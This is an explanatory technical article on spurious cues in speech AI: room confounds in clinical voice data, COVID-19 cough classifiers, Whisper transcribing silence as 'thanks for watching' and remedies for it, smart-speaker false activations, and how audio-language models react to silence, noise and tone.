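Suppose a team records 20 patients in a clinic and 20 healthy volunteers in a university office. It trains a model on 15 people from each group and tests it on the other five from each, so no speaker is in both sets. A model that has learned to identify patients by the clinic's echo still classifies all ten test speakers correctly. This can happen with real data too. Schu and colleagues held out one speaker at a time on UA-Speech, and most of their classifiers still recognised the patients from the silences.

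No other split of these recordings would help. Splitting by session puts both the clinic and the office in the training and test sets, and holding out the clinic leaves only healthy people to train on. Because everyone recorded in a room has the same label, the 40 people provide only two observations, one per room, for separating the effect of the illness from the effect of the room. The team has to collect new data, for example by recording healthy volunteers in the clinic.

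### COVID-19 and the effect of recruitment

How people join a study can also make a cue correlate with the label, even if they all record themselves at home. Many researchers trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers reporting promising results, 44 of them with an AUC or F1 above 0.90.

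For their own study, part of the UK government's response to the pandemic, they collected recordings from 67,842 people with PCR test results, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Participants coughed, breathed out sharply and read a sentence aloud. A neural network that used the recordings of the sentence performed best. Its AUC was 0.846 on a random split that put no one in both the training and test sets.

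Some participants came from a survey that sampled the population at random. Others came through the national testing service, where most people got tested because they had symptoms. As a result, symptoms and infection were closely linked among the participants.

| Share of all participants | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| With symptoms | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| Without symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% |

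About 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected participants. A rule that predicts infection for anyone with symptoms therefore has an AUC of 0.85 without using any audio, the same as the network. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the same rule would have an AUC of only 0.73 in a general population where 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms.

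To find out whether the network could detect anything else, the researchers built a new test set of matched participants. They grouped people by age band, gender, recruitment channel and six variables for symptoms and asthma, then chose equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group. Among the resulting 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, having symptoms no longer predicted infection. The network's AUC fell to 0.619, with a 95% margin of error of 0.025.

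COVID-19 causes coughing, so a cough is not simply a shortcut here. Recruitment made the link between them stronger than in the general population, but matching removes the whole link, including the real part. The 0.619 therefore measures what the audio adds to known symptoms, not how well the classifier would work in use.

Coppock and colleagues assembled a test set with the proportions of symptoms they had assumed for the general population. From audio alone, the network had an AUC of 0.733, slightly below the 0.757 of a simple classifier using reported symptoms and personal details such as age. Combining the two gave 0.787, so the audio added some information. On another group's COVID-19 dataset, the gap between audio and symptoms was larger, with AUCs of 0.68 for audio and 0.81 for symptoms.

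The network might have missed a real sign of infection in the voice because symptoms were easier to learn. If so, training it on matched participants as well should have helped, but the AUC on the matched test set rose only to 0.635, an increase within the margin of error. The matched training set was smaller, at 5,198 people, so this result does not rule out a weak sign that would take more data to learn.

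The remaining 0.619 also does not prove that the network detected the infection itself. Matching can balance only what the researchers measured, so infected people may still have differed from uninfected people in symptoms they did not report or in where they recorded themselves. In two exploratory analyses, Coppock and colleagues found signs that such differences explain part of the remaining performance, but they do not consider the results conclusive.

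## Why does a speech recogniser write sentences when nobody has spoken?

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, often turns silence, music or traffic noise into "thank you" or "thanks for watching". One possible cause is the way it generates text, and another is the web transcripts it was trained on. Experiments so far do not clearly distinguish between these explanations.

### From 30 seconds of sound to text

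Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, padding shorter files to fit, and an encoder turns each window into embeddings. A decoder then produces the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, based on the embeddings and the tokens so far, and in the simplest setting the program picks the most likely one. In long recordings the decoder can also receive the previous window's text, so an invented sentence can affect the text that follows.

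Each transcript starts with language and task markers and finishes with an end marker. During training, Radford and colleagues put the "no speech" marker in place of the language marker. In normal use, the software reads this marker's probability but does not let the decoder output it. As Zolkepli points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the decoder cannot produce silence as a token. The transcript stays empty only if the end marker is the most likely token from the start.

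The software then discards a window's text if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. Because both conditions must hold, a "thank you" whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.8 stays even when the no-speech probability is 0.95. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that invented text often passes this check because Whisper assigns it a high probability and assigns the no-speech marker a low one.

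### How often it happens

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, studied recordings in which people do speak. They took 13,140 segments, averaging about 10 seconds, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the segments through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023 and looked for transcripts with extra text that changed between runs. After checking by hand, they counted 187 segments (1.4%) with invented text. These segments produced 312 affected transcripts, 38% of which contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. In one transcript, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" to the end of a sentence about Cinderella.

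Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Non-speech made up 41% of the audio in the aphasia group and 15% in the control group. In a regression that also included age, number of words and other factors, a larger share of non-speech was associated with more invented text. By that estimate, the 26-point difference in non-speech between the groups raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, so non-speech probably explains only part of the difference in invented text. Within each group, the share of non-speech was less than 2 percentage points higher in segments with invented text than in the rest.

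The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any phrase that came out the same both times. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for 12 of the 187 segments. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI did not do so for any of the 187. That comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had selected the segments for Whisper's errors. Newer recognisers from other companies also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each output text for 25.2% of a set of noise files, and FunASR for 29.3%.

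*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, by Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, measured how often Whisper produces text from recordings without speech. They collected 301,317 recordings of everyday sounds, noise and silence, and excluded any whose labels suggested voices or music. Whisper large-v3 produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%.

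The length of the clip strongly affected how often the recogniser invented text. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, and the share that produced text was 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 and 62.3% at 30. The text also changed with the length. At 30 seconds, only 17.8% of the invented transcripts matched those from the original clips.

Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, made with six noise levels and seven lengths. The model wrote words for 26 of them (61.9%) and produced some output, even if only a full stop, for all 42. It also wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Some of the music may contain singing, so the figure for other sounds is more reliable.

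### Why the published rates differ so much

Koenecke and colleagues tested recordings of people talking, where the spoken words usually determine the transcript, while the other two studies used files without speech, where any text is an error. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the 1.4% rate Koenecke and colleagues found and the rates of 40% or more in the other studies.

The definition of an error also matters. Aparin and colleagues tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of street noise. So did Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) in *Calm-Whisper* and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, but each group counted errors differently.

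| Study | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output at all | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | No-speech probability below 0.6, or average log-probability above −1 | 96.0% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after rejecting clips with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.1% |

Cutting a dataset's clips to the speech can hide the problem almost completely. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two signs of failure, a token repeated six or more times and words transcribed where a voice activity detector found no speech. AudioSet, which comes from YouTube, had such failures in 54.7% of clips. GigaSpeech, made from podcasts and YouTube, had them in 0.41%, because its makers had cut the clips this way.

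The choice of test clips can also exaggerate the problem. Zolkepli reports that large-v3 wrote words on 99.9% of 4,421 real clips without detectable speech, but most of these clips came from a search that kept recordings on which large-v3 had failed. The figure therefore does not show how common such failures are.

### Language habits or wrong transcripts?

Both explanations are easier to follow with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a text given the audio is proportional to

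p(audio | text) × p(text)

How probable a text is, given a recording, depends on how well the sound fits the text and how likely the text was beforehand. Suppose "thank you" is 100 times as common as "thank Hugh". If a clear recording fits "thank Hugh" 1,000 times better, "thank Hugh" is 10 times as probable. Silence fits both equally badly, so "thank you" remains 100 times as probable. Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately, but a well-trained network should behave roughly as if it did.

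According to the language-habit explanation, when the audio is weak, the decoder chooses words mostly by which ones tend to follow the words before them. Some invented text fits this explanation well. In one of Koenecke and colleagues' examples, a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, and the transcript continued, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The recipe followed from the preceding words, since nothing in the sound suggested one.

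Experiments on the network also suggest that the decoder is responsible. Wang and colleagues switched off three of the 20 attention heads in Whisper's decoder, which control how much each earlier token influences the next. The error rate on UrbanSound8K fell from 99.97% to 24.1%. They also tested Conformer-CTC, a recogniser without a text-generating decoder, and it wrote text for only 13.5% of the clips. However, the two recognisers learned from different data, so the decoder may not fully explain the gap. Switching off parts of the decoder also doesn't rule out bad training data as a cause, because Whisper would store any false link between silence and a phrase there.

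The wrong-transcript explanation is that the training data paired speechless audio with text, and the network learned the connection. For example, a video might end with music while its subtitles still show a thank-you or the subtitler's name. Aparin and colleagues state this as the cause but do not test it. Radford and colleagues did find many incomplete and badly aligned transcripts when they inspected their data, and removed the low-quality sources they identified.

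The invented phrases fit this account. Barański and colleagues repeatedly got a credit to the subtitling community Amara, and in *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) the transcript of one interview ended with a German subtitle credit. People rarely say such credits aloud. Some outputs also match the sound, which a tendency to produce common phrases would not explain alone. For example, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that Whisper transcribed a dog's barking as "dog" several times, perhaps because it had learned from subtitles that describe sounds.

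Early versions of Whisper also tended to guess speakers' names, and Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly training the network on transcripts without names.

But the phrases mainly show where the words came from. If "thanks for watching" is common in web transcripts, a decoder could output it when nobody has spoken, even if every training example of it had accompanied a real voice. Koenecke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube for GPT-4, but that concerns what Whisper transcribed, not what it was trained on.

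Together, the two causes could make text the normal response to silence even if only a minority of the training transcripts are wrong. As a simplified case, imagine 1,000 speechless training windows, of which 900 have the no-speech marker, 60 wrongly have "thanks for watching" and 40 have other text. A network that learned these proportions exactly would give the no-speech marker a probability of 90%. But the software then supplies a language marker, which only the 100 wrongly labelled windows had in training. Of those, 60% have "thanks for watching" and none has an empty transcript. The invented phrase would also pass the software's check, because its average log-probability is well above −1.

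*Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) mentions a related hypothesis, that Whisper was trained on too few examples of speechless audio paired with an empty transcript. The researchers therefore added 100 hours of such examples to their own training data. Radford and colleagues, who developed Whisper, had used only some of the speechless segments available to them.

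### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same audio, once with the original transcripts and once with the text removed from every window without speech. If wrong transcripts are the cause, the second network should produce far less text during silence. If it still produces as much, the language patterns it has learned are the better explanation. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so outside researchers would have to use another collection and probably a smaller network.

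Researchers could also keep the data and change the decoder. Radford and colleagues suggested training a version of Whisper without a text-generating decoder to find out what makes Whisper robust. If that version still produced subtitle credits over music, the training pairs would be the likely source.

When Whisper transcribes silence as "thanks for watching", it is using a learned shortcut in the strict sense if silence predicted that phrase in the training data and Whisper relies on the connection. The decoder may instead produce common phrases whenever there is no speech to transcribe. Silence would then still be a spurious trigger, but Whisper need not have learned any link between silence and those phrases.

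### How filtered transcripts can pass the fault on

Developers often run Whisper over unlabelled audio and train another recogniser on the transcripts. Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper and NVIDIA's Granary corpus all come from this process. Developers filter the transcripts to keep invented text out of the training data. *MOSEL* (2024), for example, flags segments in which Whisper invented text, typically over noise or music, so that users can leave them out.

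Zolkepli argues that filtering out these transcripts hides the fault without correcting it. Suppose Whisper transcribes 10,000 clips, of which 300 contain no speech, and it writes "thank you" for 200 of those and nothing for the other 100. A filter deletes the 200, and may delete the other 100 too because an empty transcript looks like a failure. If it does, the student trains on 9,700 clips that all contain speech and never sees noise paired with an empty transcript. Keeping the 300 clips and giving each an empty transcript would provide those examples.

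This argument is based on the training data, since Zolkepli did not test any of these student models. There is some evidence that students don't always inherit the fault in full. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Distil-Whisper's developers that it is less prone than Whisper to invent text in long recordings. Canary-1B-v2, which learned from Granary, was also trained on non-speech audio to reduce the problem.

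### Speech detectors, thresholds and phrase lists

The simplest repair is to run a voice activity detector (VAD) first and send only the detected speech to Whisper. To test this, Barański and colleagues took short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added up to 30 seconds of other sounds before the speech, after it or both. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for each repair when the sounds did not overlap the speech.

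| Repair | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 68.3% |
| Whisper's option to skip long silences | 39.8% |
| Removing repetitions and listed phrases | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD | 8.0% |
| Silero VAD and phrase removal | 6.5% |

The choice of detector matters, and even a good one makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that a version of Silero was right on only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. Much of that noise would still reach Whisper.

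Changing the no-speech threshold achieves little. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered it from 0.6 to 0.5, Whisper large-v3's average error rate on three sets of non-speech audio fell only from about 47% to 46%. Some software that companies use to run Whisper, such as vLLM, does not offer this threshold.

Phrase lists have a different weakness, which is that they can match real speech, because people sometimes say "thank you". Barański and colleagues left it off their list for that reason, although it was the most common invented output. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own list from one dataset, and it lowered the error rate on UrbanSound8K only from 76.1% to 75.4%. Zolkepli merged several lists into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. About 54% of large-v3's outputs on speechless clips matched a phrase exactly, but so did roughly a fifth of outputs on clips with speech. Such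 a list is safe only if another method has already established that nobody is speaking.

### Projection of internal activity

Whisper's internal activity contains information about whether it has invented its text. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that simple classifiers could often predict poor transcripts from the decoder's activity. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) found that when no correct transcript was available, such classifiers worked better than checking the text.

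Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala use this information to change the output without retraining. They collect the decoder's activity, a long list of numbers, for noise clips that produce text and for noise clips that do not. They subtract one group from the other and find the directions in which the two differ most. While Whisper runs, they remove the part of its activity that lies along those directions. For a single direction b of length 1, the activity h becomes

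h′ = h − α(h · b)b

where α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), b is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4). For large-v3 they remove four directions in one late layer. This raises the no-speech probability on noise, so the usual threshold rejects more of the invented text.

Applying the projection to every file cut the average error rate across three model sizes and three datasets from 31.3% to 2.4%. But with large-v3 it also discarded 10.5% of the clips in a LibriSpeech test set of clear audiobook speech. A gated version applies the projection only if Whisper's initial no-speech probability is at least 0.05. Its average error rate was 3.7%, and with large-v3 it discarded 2.9% of those clips.

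An ordinary speech detector compares well with gated projection. On the same three noise datasets, large-v3 had an average error rate of 5.2% with the detector from WhisperX, a modified version of Whisper, and 4.1% with gated projection. The detector rejected none of the LibriSpeech clips, and the word error rate on clear speech was 2.7%, compared with 6.2% for projection. Projection is therefore most useful where developers cannot add a separate detector.

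Aparin and colleagues instead changed the encoder's activity. Their strongest setting lowered large-v3's error rate on noise from 86.9% to 27.3%, but raised the character error rate on a set of Chinese recordings from 9.3% to 59.9%. They attribute the increase partly to their tool for altering the activity, which had not been trained on Chinese speech.

### Fine-tuning on noise can silence real speech

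Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so the fix works with any software. Wang and colleagues trained Whisper's whole decoder on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The error rate on UrbanSound8K fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on LibriSpeech rose to 100%, which made the model useless for transcription. Training only the three attention heads they had identified gave an error rate of 15.5% on UrbanSound8K and left the LibriSpeech result almost unchanged. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, though, so it is a poor test of whether the model can still transcribe "thanks for watching" when someone actually says it.

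Zolkepli tested that with 6,267 synthetic recordings, in 83 languages, of phrases that speech recognisers commonly invent. A Malaysian version of Whisper, whose training had included non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But it recovered 41.1% of the spoken phrases, while the model it was based on recovered 68.0%, and it produced nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. Its specialisation in Malay may explain some of the loss on other languages.

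To isolate the effect of the training data, Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair shared the same settings and the same 36,183 clips, 77% of which had an empty transcript. One run also included 22,845 synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you", with correct transcripts, so its training data had examples where the phrase was correct as well as examples where an empty transcript was. With the added recordings, the model wrote fewer words on real speechless clips in 31 pairs and recovered more of the spoken phrases in 32.

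In the best run, errors on room tone fell from 61.9% to 2.4% (one clip out of 42), while phrase recovery rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. The table compares this run with the other run in its pair. The last column is the average character error rate on read speech in 58 languages.

| Model | Words on real speechless clips | Spoken phrases recovered | LibriSpeech WER | Errors in 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
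| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuned with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

In this pair, as in one other, the spoken phrases did not make the model write less on speechless clips. The run without them wrote less over noise but also missed almost half of the real phrases. The better model still wrote words on nearly half of the speechless clips, so it would benefit from a speech detector placed before it. It also became less accurate across the 58 languages, and testing in English alone would have shown little of this loss.

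The experiment does not show how much the particular phrases matter. Adding them also lowered the share of empty transcripts in the training data from 77% to 47%, so adding the same number of ordinary spoken sentences might have had some of the same effect. The phrase test may also overstate how well the fine-tuned models perform, because it uses synthetic speech from the same collection as their training data.

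Developers who chose between these models by training loss would usually have picked the worse one. Empty transcripts are easy to predict, so the runs with more of them generally ended with a lower loss, even though the resulting models recovered fewer of the spoken words.

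## Can sounds without words change what a voice assistant does?

Yes, but most documented accidental activations of smart speakers came from speech that resembled the wake word. Wordless sounds have had their clearest effects in laboratory tests of newer models. For each request, an assistant detects a wake word such as "Alexa", determines whether the person is addressing it, waits for the end of the request, and produces an answer. A stray sound can interfere with any of these steps. Developers often build separate programs for them, though *SELMA* (2025) describes a single model that detects the wake word, recognises speech addressed to the device and transcribes it.

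### What wakes a smart speaker

The wake-word detector is a small program that runs on the device all the time. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to a first-generation Amazon Echo and determined how its detector works. The detector gives a possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.57, the speaker lights up and starts sending audio to Amazon, where a larger model checks for the wake word again. Below that, it uploads nothing. The threshold falls to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or is in a call, so a sound that scores 0.5 wakes it then but not at other times.

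The researchers measured accidental activations by putting 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber and attaching light sensors to their status lights. They played 13 days of television, news and speech datasets twice, replayed each suspicious passage ten times, and excluded passages that contained the wake word or a related word. Microsoft's Cortana had 197 accidental activations, "Alexa" 99, Google's assistant 16 and Apple's Siri 8.

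Most of the roughly 500 activations came from speech, often from similar-sounding phrases such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" or "a city" for "Hey Siri". Only two came from other sounds. A ringing phone activated a speaker set to "Amazon", and a car horn activated one set to "Alexa". The television shows contained plenty of other sound effects, none of which woke a speaker. Six hours of environmental noise also activated none of the speakers, but that alone is weak evidence, because a speaker that wakes once every two hours would still have about a 5% chance of not waking in six.

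About half of the accidental activations also got past the check on the manufacturer's server, but the share varied by wake word, and only 8 of Cortana's 197 did. Schönherr and colleagues found that, in scenes from *Game of Thrones*, "a letter" got past both of Alexa's checks, while "we like some privacy" got past only the one on the device.

In a second large study, *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to speakers with four different assistants, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The highest rate for any one speaker and show was 0.95 activations per hour. Most activations did not recur when the same audio played again, which makes them harder to explain. In the other study, about three quarters of the activations on Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of ten replays, but that study had already excluded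 any that never recurred.

For many of these activations, the subtitles contained nothing that sounded like the wake word. Wordless sounds were not necessarily responsible, since Spanish dialogue, singing and unclear speech caused several of them. Dubois and colleagues often could not reproduce an activation by reading the subtitles aloud, so they concluded that the actor's voice, the background music and the room all contributed. They left the effect of non-verbal noises as an open question. Both studies tested speakers sold in 2019 and 2020, so the rates may differ for current products.

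A detector that mistakes "a lesson" for "Alexa" is using the right cue, the sound of the word, but misjudging it. The phone and car horn cases show that a detector can be sensitive to other sounds, but nobody has shown that it had learned to associate either sound with the wake word.

### Why a detector can mistake noise for a word

A detector can respond to a sound because its training included no similar sounds to reject. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, trained small networks to recognise ten spoken commands for a drone. A network trained on clean recordings correctly identified 98.0% of clean words, but it also detected a word in every clip of rotor noise without speech. Training with the noise of a different drone lowered this false-alarm rate to 3.6%.

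That training did not prepare the networks for other sounds. On real recordings with alarms, traffic, footsteps or crying, they gave false commands about 25 to 50 times an hour, compared with about once an hour for most versions on rotor noise alone. Adding environmental sounds and overlapping speech to the training data, without changing the labels, lowered the rate from 42 to 27 an hour in one network and from 29 to 13 in a smaller one. The networks were reacting to unfamiliar sounds, since nothing in the training data linked an alarm to a command.

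Removing the background level from the input increased false commands. With one such method, they rose from 0.8 to 7.7 an hour on rotor noise, because the overall level, though it can look like a nuisance, helps to distinguish noise from a faint word.

Some developers include difficult negative examples from the start. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a wake-word dataset with clipped fragments such as "hey d-" and recordings of background sound alone. Such examples guard against accidental triggers but not against triggers that an attacker has planted.

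### Is the person talking to the device?

Many assistants accept follow-up questions without a wake word, and people sometimes press a phone's assistant button by accident. Developers therefore train detectors of device-directed speech, which separate requests from background talk. Some detectors use a transcript, while others use the audio itself, which includes the speaker's intonation and loudness, echo, and background noise.

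In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) describe a detector of the second kind that they built at Apple. Its best version had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.05% when people said "Hey" and the assistant's name, 4.19% with the name alone and 8.70% for follow-up speech with neither. They trained it on 2,700 hours of audio, adding simulated room echoes and remnants of the device's own playback. These additions should make it harder for the detector to rely on one kind of room. Apple describes another sound-only detector that rejects 87% of false activations while accepting 99% of real requests.

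Even a legitimate cue such as questioning intonation can mislead these detectors. People often use it to address a device, but television characters also use it when talking to each other. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), the false-trigger rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on, and such questions were the most common cause.

The way developers label their data can also turn background noise into a shortcut. Garg, Rudovic and colleagues (2022), in *Device-Directed Speech Detection*, wanted to detect accidental button presses without paying people to label the training recordings. In a small hand-labelled sample, the speech in real requests was on average about 20 dB louder than the noise, while in accidental recordings the two were about equally loud. They therefore labelled the training data by a rule:

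| Speech compared with noise | Text classifier's verdict on the transcript | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 dB louder | Background speech | Unintended |
| At least 15 dB louder | Not background speech | Intended |
| Any other combination | | Recording discarded |

Every noisy recording was labelled "unintended" and every clear one "intended", so the noise level alone predicted every label. A real request from a noisy kitchen could not appear as an example of "intended" speech. On test recordings labelled by people, predicting the label from noise was right only 75% of the time where the rule applied.

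A network that used only the sound had an equal error rate (EER) of 18.4% on the test recordings and rejected many real requests. A much smaller model trained on the same labels, but using a speech recogniser's candidate transcripts, reached 4.8%. When the sound network was also trained to match the smaller model's scores, its EER fell to 6.2%. Garg and colleagues warn that a large network can easily overfit the biases in this kind of sampling.

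A noise shortcut would produce these results, but they do not prove that the network learned one. The researchers did not test whether changing the noise in a recording changed the decision, and ordinary labelling errors could also have misled the network. Noise is also partly real evidence, because a phone in a pocket tends to make noisy recordings.

### When is the request over?

The simplest way for a voice assistant to detect the end of a request is to wait for a pause of a fixed length. Sound from a television can then keep it recording after the person has finished, and a hesitation can make it stop listening too early. The way an assistant detects the end of speech also affects how much it records after an accidental activation. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, a tenth of the accidental activations of Apple's HomePod lasted 10 seconds or longer, long enough to capture part of a private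 conversation.

### Silence added to a written question

Stray sounds can also change an assistant's answer. Whisper can invent text when given silence, so an assistant that transcribes requests may receive words nobody said. Audio-language models can give a different answer even when the whole question is in writing. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave six open models written questions from the standard tests GSM8K (arithmetic), ARC-Challenge (science) and MMLU (many subjects), and added five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint synthetic noise, or an everyday sound such as rain.

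The table gives the accuracy of two of the models. The figures in brackets are the share of answers that switched between right and wrong compared with no audio.

| Model and test | No audio | Silence | Noise | Everyday sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, arithmetic | 79.2% | 79.2% (10.2%) | 78.6% (9.6%) | 77.9% (10.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, science | 77.8% | 77.7% (9.0%) | 77.1% (10.1%) | 76.5% (11.4%) |
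| Phi-4-Multimodal, arithmetic | 81.2% | 80.2% (13.0%) | 80.3% (14.4%) | 79.0% (14.6%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, science | 78.8% | 76.3% (15.7%) | 74.4% (16.6%) | 75.4% (16.2%) |

Silence did not change Qwen's accuracy in arithmetic, because about 5% of its answers went from right to wrong and as many went from wrong to right. Longer silences and louder noise had larger effects. Larger models were generally more stable, and telling models to focus on the useful input did not reliably help.

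Models often choose their words partly at random, so answers can also differ between two runs with the same input. Random choice does not explain the figures in the table, because both models always picked the most likely next token. However, Li and colleagues do not report a second run without audio, which would show how many answers change because of small differences in computation.

A comparison of different sounds suggests that much of the effect is general instability. Replacing silence with noise changed the correctness of 5.7% of Qwen's arithmetic answers and 8.3% of Phi's. Both figures are more than half the share that changed when silence was first added, although neither silence nor noise contains any information about the question.

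The researchers also sampled eight answers to each question at random and took the most common one, which averages out much of the chance variation. For Qwen in arithmetic, this reduced the share of answers that changed with silence from 10.2% to 4.3%, and accuracy was almost the same with silence (85.3%) as without audio (85.5%). Phi's accuracy in science, by contrast, fell from 83.7% without audio to 76.2% with everyday sounds, a bigger drop than without this voting. About 10% of its answers went from right to wrong, and fewer than 3% went from wrong to right. Chance would have produced similar numbers in both directions, so the sounds did make this model worse at science questions.

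Even this shows only sensitivity. There is no evidence that training had linked silence or rain to particular wrong answers.

### When the words outweigh the voice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite problem, in which models' responses depend too little on sound. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, asked two models about recordings and then replaced the recordings with silence. Audio Flamingo 3 often kept reasoning about sounds that were no longer there, while Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it could hear nothing. When the researchers overlaid recordings of animals with a voice repeating a wrong answer, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy in identifying the animals fell from about 75% to 25%.

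*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on more than 2,700 clips. In many of them, the words conflicted with the sound. A speaker might say something happy in a sad tone, or talk about a kitchen over traffic noise. The models had to identify the emotion, the surroundings, or the speaker's age and gender from the sound.

No model identified more than 14.6% of the conflicting emotions, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Accuracy was at most 14.3% for background sounds but reached 72.8% for the speaker's age and gender. A misleading written description affected some models even more. When the prompt gave the wrong emotion, GPT-4o-Audio followed it 94.8% of the time, even though the words in the recording matched the tone.

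Scores below chance show that the models were following the words. In most recordings, people who sound sad also say sad things, so a model can learn the shortcut of naming the emotion from the words instead of the tone. The emotion figures need some caution because human listeners identified only 51.7% of the emotions in a sample of the clips. They did much better on background sounds (75.0%) and made no mistakes on age and gender.

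Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the sound but do not act on it, because the models' results often differed between clips where the words and tone matched and clips where they conflicted. This difference cannot show that the models perceive the sound, because a model that received only the transcript would produce it too. For a happy sentence, that model would answer "happy" whatever the tone, so it would be right when the voice was happy and wrong when it was sad.

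### Cues that a model recognises but does not use

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *VoxSafeBench* because they asked the models directly about each cue. Their benchmark has 22 tasks in English and Chinese. In one, a child asks how to drill holes in a wall, and a good answer mentions that the speaker is a child and suggests getting an adult's help. Before each task, they reminded the models that the right answer might depend on the voice or the background.

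Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 90.0% of the children's voices when asked whether the speaker was a child or an adult, but took the speaker's age into account in only 0.5% of its answers to the requests. Gemini-3-Pro identified 83.1% of the voices and took age into account in 39.5% of its answers, which rose to 85.0% when the researchers wrote "the speaker is a child" in the prompt. Gemini-3-Pro could therefore usually recognise a child's voice, and usually adapted its answer when told the speaker was a child, but often did not adapt its answer based on the voice alone.

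Other failures had different causes. Mimo-Audio missed the cue, identifying only 1.0% of the children's voices. With angry speakers, Gemini-3-Pro tried to calm the situation in only 32.0% of cases even when the prompt mentioned the anger, which suggests that it had not learned the expected response. Most of the voices were synthetic, but using human recordings for four of the tasks changed average scores by at most 3.2 percentage points.

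Noise can change a model's response even when tone of voice does not. To use a sad tone, the model must learn a consistent link between that tone and the answer "sad", which it is unlikely to do if the words usually reveal the emotion. Noise can affect the response without such a link, because it only has to shift the probabilities slightly at a point where two continuations are almost equally likely.

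Suppose a model solving an arithmetic problem assigns a probability of 0.41 to "multiply" as the next word and 0.40 to "divide". A recording of silence adds tokens to the input, which may be enough to make "divide" more likely and change the rest of the solution. If the words of a sentence give "happy" a probability of 0.90, the same small shift would not change the answer. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits the many changes in both directions that Li and colleagues found with Qwen.

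### Voices and backgrounds that do affect the answer

In some tasks, cues other than words influence a model in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues had two candidates read the same script and asked models to choose between them, for example for a job. The two recordings differed in only one feature, such as the speaker's gender or accent, or the background noise. They repeated each test with the order reversed, so a preference for the first voice could not explain the results.

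For occupations dominated by women, the share of Gemini-3-Flash's answers that matched the stereotype was 44.8 percentage points higher than the share that went against it. Its choices also differed significantly from chance in the other four comparisons, including the one where it judged social status and only the background noise changed. Part of this bias came from forcing the models to choose. When the researchers offered a neutral option, the average bias across the models fell from 14.5 to 8.9 points.

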